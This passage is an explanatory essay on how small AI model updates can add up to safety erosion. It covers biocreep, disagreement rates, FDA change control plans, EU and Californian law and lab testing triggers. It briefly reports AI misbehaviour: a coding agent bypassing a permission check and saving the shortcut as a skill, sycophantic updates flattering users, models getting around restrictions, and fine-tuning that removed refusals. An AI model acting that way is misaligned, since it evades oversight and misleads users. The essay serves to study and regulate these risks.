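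Researchers disagree about how often biocreep occurs. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010), Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of drug trials and found it to be rare, except when the older drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a company that keeps proposing changes to a medical algorithm. Biocreep occurred regularly under simple approval rules, but rules that limited the rate of bad approvals over the whole series controlled it and still let most good changes through. One likely reason for the difference is that a software company can propose far more changes than a drug company can run trials, so at least one bad change is more likely to be approved by chance.

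The table applies this to an AI system, with invented figures. The operator uses a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percentage point, each comparison has a standard error of 0.2 points, and every release is really 0.4 points worse than the one before it.

| Release | Total true loss | Chance of passing against the previous release | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
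| 1 | 0.4 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 91% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 91% | Almost 0% |

If the operator always compares with the previous release, there is about a 40% chance that all ten pass, which leaves the system 4 points worse under a rule that seemed to allow a loss of 1. The real chance is probably higher, because companies usually adjust a failed candidate and test it again.

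Most updates are meant to improve a model, so a steady decline in its main abilities is unlikely. Safety is more likely to decline, because developers often train for something else. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety-property erosion" for successive updates that weaken a protection while improving performance on tasks. The fine-tuning experiments it cites show that a single update can do this. They don't establish whether protections survive a long series of different updates, so the evidence for erosion from one update is much stronger than the evidence for cumulative erosion.

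### The disagreement rate

An operator can also limit how much behaviour changes in any direction. The disagreement rate between versions A and B is the share of test requests on which they get different results, for example because one refuses and the other complies:

d(A, B) = (requests with different results) / (all requests).

Suppose an operator makes twenty updates and each changes the result on at most 1% of requests. If the first and last versions disagree about a request, at least one update along the way must have changed its result. The total disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of the separate rates,

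d(V₀, V₂₀) ≤ d(V₀, V₁) + d(V₁, V₂) + … + d(V₁₉, V₂₀) ≤ 20%.

If 20 updates each change the pass-or-fail results of 1% of requests, the total change reaches 20% only if every update affects different requests. If each update affects a random 1%, some changes cancel earlier ones and the expected total is about 17%. If each update undoes the one before, the total is zero. The operator can't tell from the separate rates which of these has happened, so the operator has to compare the first and last versions directly.

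Noise is another reason to compare the first version directly with the last, because that comparison includes the noise only once. In Kübler and colleagues' reruns, even an unchanged model gave different results on more than 1% of tasks, so a strict 1% limit would have rejected a version identical to the old one. An operator who adds up twenty such readings of 2% will record 40% disagreement although nothing has changed.

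The rate is an average, so it can hide a complete change in a small category, such as the 1% of requests that might concern suicide. Operators should therefore set separate limits for the categories that matter most. They also need to check whether the changes are for better or worse, because the rate counts a corrected mistake and a new one equally.

### Ways to stop the slide

The most direct remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference version, as in the last column of the table. This requires more shared tasks as the versions grow apart. For a standard error of 0.2 points, an operator needs about 12,500 shared tasks if the two versions' results differ on 5% of them, and about 50,000 if they differ on 20%.

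The reference can also be a poor standard. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version that was itself sycophantic, and a test that only compared later versions with it would have accepted the same amount of flattery. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) is a proposal for judging deployed AI systems by their costs and failures. It sets an absolute cap on the probability of each severe harm and compares the usefulness of two systems only if both stay under the caps. A fixed reference is most useful alongside such caps, for behaviour that has no obvious limit.

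A total change budget sets how far a system may move from the approved version before it needs a new approval. In the earlier example of a model with 0.4% harmful answers and a limit of 1%, the budget is 0.6 percentage points. Suppose each update adds 0.05 points, and each measurement could be off by up to 0.1 points. If the operator counts each update at its worst case, 0.15 points, the budget allows four updates. If the operator instead measures the total change from the approved version each time, the error counts only once and the budget allows ten. The certified regions of weights described earlier are also budgets, since each update can use up some of the remaining room.

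A budget covers only the behaviours on the operator's list. A periodic full re-evaluation can include open-ended testing, in which people look for problems nobody has thought to measure, but many updates can be released between evaluations. OpenAI documented its small model GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and published updates on 7 and 29 October. At that pace, a company that re-evaluated its models every six months would release about ten versions between full evaluations.

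Keeping old versions in working order makes the other remedies more useful. A company that develops a test for flattery after a scandal can run it on every version it has kept and find the release in which flattery began to rise. Old scores are a poor substitute for rerunning tests on old versions. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in earlier reports, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

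Keeping old versions also makes a rollback possible, but restoring the weights may not be enough. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and gets a high score for the finished task. If developers then train a new model on the agent's work, the model may learn the shortcut too. If it does, neither deleting the skill nor restoring the old model would be enough on its own, because the shortcut would be in both the saved skill and the new model's weights.

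### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A regulator that demanded a full review of every retraining would discourage companies from fixing known faults. In December 2022 the US Congress therefore allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can later make any change in the plan without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to the guidance, a plan should contain:

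- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and specifies whether it will be automatic or manual, and whether all devices will get it or only some. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks. If a change fails, the manufacturer doesn't release it and keeps a record of the failure.
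- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and compares the changed device with the device as it was before any of the changes. It also considers how one change affects another, and the combined effect of them all.

The impact assessment addresses two weaknesses of small steps by covering combinations of changes and using a fixed reference. The law also protects against drift. US manufacturers can bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The predicate can be the version of a device that the FDA originally cleared, but not a version later changed under a plan.

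Chains of predicates have caused trouble before. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a metal-on-metal hip implant, which its manufacturer had recalled in 2010, back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Each device only had to resemble an earlier one, so the implant reached patients without a clinical trial of its own. The 2022 law stops AI updates from lengthening such chains between reviews, though a manufacturer can still add a link by having the updated version cleared separately.

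A modification made under a plan should keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn a program that checks X-rays for fractures into one that looks for cancer. If the manufacturer makes a change the plan doesn't list, or tests a listed change by a different method, the ordinary rules apply, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

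### The FDA's example of a hospital alarm

The FDA described a hypothetical program in a 2019 discussion paper that led to these plans. The program monitors an intensive care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms while keeping the program at least as sensitive to real emergencies.

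In the first scenario, the manufacturer retrains the program on new data and tests it by the agreed method. The program gives fewer false alarms and detects as many emergencies as before, so the manufacturer can release it without another review. In the second scenario, the retrained program can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't include that claim, so the FDA has to review the new version first, even though the program has improved. Doctors might rely on a prediction differently from an alarm, and the agreed tests did not cover the effects of this.

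To test whether an update is "at least as sensitive", the protocol must name the version it is compared with and the margin allowed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the approved program detects 95% of emergencies and the protocol lets each update's detection rate fall 1 percentage point below the previous version's. After five updates, the program could miss 10% of emergencies instead of 5%, even though each update followed the protocol. A permanent minimum detection rate of 94% would prevent this.

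A similar plan for a chatbot could list changes such as shorter replies or a new source of user feedback, with a test for each. A plan based on OpenAI's own tests probably would not have prevented the company's sycophantic update of April 2025, because none of those tests checked for sycophancy. Approval in advance works best for a product with one clear purpose and a few outcomes that staff can measure, which describes a hospital alarm far better than a general chatbot.

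### Substantial changes in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

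The European exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but for most high-risk uses the provider does the assessment itself, so no regulator has to approve the plan beforehand. The definition also concerns a single change and doesn't explicitly mention the combined effect of small ones. A provider will still catch a gradual decline if it tests every version against the same requirements, but it may miss the decline if it only checks whether the latest change affected compliance.

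The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

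Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, whether a change to a general-purpose model creates a new model depends partly on who makes the change. Another company that modifies the model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much computation it takes. It is part of the same model's lifecycle, and developers of the most powerful models must assess risks continuously throughout that lifecycle.

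The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers of those models a way to meet this duty. They describe each model's risks and safeguards in a model report, and they must update it when they have reason to think a change has undermined the report's case for the model's safety. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, turns the code into a testing schedule. The developer runs a full assessment before release and whenever a model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration change materially. It runs lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more staff access to it. Effective compute counts improvements in training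 methods as well as more computation.

The template requires a full assessment of the developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception covers a model whose capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report. Another covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" for each risk. This second exception protects against drift only if the comparison model has had a full assessment. If each model could be approved by comparison with the one before it, small losses in safety could add up, as in biocreep.

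California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

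The law has no numerical test for a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Outsiders can check whether a company follows its own rule, but a company that chooses a high threshold will have few updates to report. The risks the law addresses are also extreme, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. An update that made a chatbot more flattering would probably not affect these risks.

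### When laboratories test again

Companies' own policies have used several kinds of trigger for new tests. In its first safety framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat dangerous-capability tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold in risky areas, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one under which it publishes risk reports every three to six months.

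OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers every new frontier model, minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and changes in how OpenAI offers a model that make the previous assessment out of date. The time-based triggers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were better suited to small changes that accumulate, because the deadline eventually arrives even if no single update looks important.

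OpenAI publishes its test results in system cards, and often reports smaller releases in addenda to existing cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) shows how much a full round of testing can include. It covers harmful requests, health advice, factual errors, whether the model fakes good behaviour during tests, and whether people can monitor its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested the model.

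On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix with results for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It also corrected some of Astra's health scores, because it had configured the earlier test wrongly, and noted changes to some of the alignment tests. Gong and colleagues use "evaluator drift" to mean changes in the criteria developers use to judge updates. Even when a company improves a test, it has to run the new test on the old version of the model before it can say whether the model got better or worse.

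Four more documents followed in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) accompanied new versions of both models for ChatGPT on 7 October. The company tested them for harmful content, behaviour with users under 18, resistance to manipulation, health advice, factual errors and deception. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered a similar range of tests for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of such documents, lists a further Luna addendum dated 29 October.

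The fourth document shows how OpenAI fits the tests to the product. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers a model for life sciences research. It includes tests of medicinal chemistry and genomics, and several tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. When OpenAI moved to GPT-6.2 in November, it published a separate system card.

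Developers have sometimes documented a change only after deploying it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update meant to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. OpenAI deployed the update on 3 October 2025 and published the addendum on 27 October. It reported that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, so users probably benefited from the early release. But outsiders could not examine the evidence until 24 days later. A developer covered by California's law can no longer wait until after deployment to publish its report if the update is large enough to count as a substantial modification.

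### The October update to ChatGPT

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began replacing the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT with GPT-6 Sol for most paying users, and on 8 October it began offering GPT-6 Luna on the free and cheapest plans. It kept both new models at the same risk levels as their predecessors, with the same safeguards, but many of the test results had changed. The figures below come from two Chinese news reports on the system card, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) and 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

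| Measure | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Sol: safety score on severe biological and chemical threats | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| Sol: gets around a restriction | 34% | 28% |
| Luna: gets around a restriction | 27% | 15.9% |
| Luna: avoids emotional reliance in users under 18 | 0.927 | 0.734 |
| Luna: average length of answers to health professionals' questions | 2,920 characters | 5,289 characters |

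Most of the safety changes in the table were improvements, but Luna became much worse at avoiding emotional reliance. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, the share of unacceptable ones rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. Even with only 100 independent test conversations per version, this change would be almost four standard errors, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The figures show a large change in a model that OpenAI was about to give to its free users, though they don't measure how often teenagers get such replies in ordinary use, because OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases.

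OpenAI's risk levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so a model can become more likely to encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it and stay at the same risk level.

The October card also shows how much the choice of reference model affects the conclusion. 华尔街见闻 reports that the new Sol and Luna resisted manipulation over several turns better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, at every level of attacker effort. Their scores were slightly lower than those of OpenAI's September versions of GPT-6, with largely overlapping margins of error. A company that compared only with GPT-5.6 could report progress and miss the drop since September, which is inconclusive but might be the first step of a decline.

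Some categories declined in two consecutive updates. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. It had seen no such increase in bad responses during live experiments, and promised to investigate the difference. Sol was also not comparable to its predecessor on gore or sexual content, and OpenAI relied on an extra safeguard to keep graphic sexual material from users. In October, 华尔街见闻 again reported declines on self-harm, gore and sexual content. Readers can't add the two declines together, because the tests may have changed in between. OpenAI could measure the total change by running the current tests on the June version.

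### Whether the triggers catch small changes

A compute threshold is a poor way to catch changes in behaviour. Guo and colleagues undid most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by training it five times over on 100 ordinary examples. If each example is about 100 tokens long, that is 50,000 tokens, against the roughly 15 trillion Meta used in pre-training, so the fine-tuning took about three billionths of the original compute. The Commission's threshold, one third of the original compute, is about 100 million times higher.

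Triggers based on capability miss a different kind of change. They respond when a model gets better at something dangerous, but the fine-tuned Llama got worse at general knowledge and became more likely to use the knowledge it already had. The word limits in Claude Code's prompt and the old instructions that returned to Grok changed behaviour without any training. A rule about "material changes" to a model's tendencies or configuration covers these cases, but only if someone recognises that the change is material. OpenAI, for example, expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle.

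An operator can avoid this circularity by running the same short set of behavioural tests on every new version, including one that differs only in its prompt, and using the results to decide whether that version needs a full assessment. The lighter tests in METR's template work this way, but the template ties them to events such as post-training and new tools, and its examples don't include prompt edits. A change in who uses the system or how they use it should also trigger the tests.

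The reasoning setting used in the tests also matters. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in ChatGPT, because most people use those, and its capability tests at the highest. Testing safety at low settings fits Kaplan's finding that reasoning can hide a harmful shift. But some users can now choose higher settings with a slider in ChatGPT, so those settings need at least a few safety tests too.

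By October 2026 OpenAI was testing behaviour even for fairly small releases, and had detected the fall in Luna's score. But a rule about when to test doesn't determine what to do with the results. A company could set a minimum score for emotional reliance in advance, measure each version against it with the current test, and hold back any version that scored below it. Without a minimum, the company can keep releasing new versions while accurately recording the decline in every addendum.
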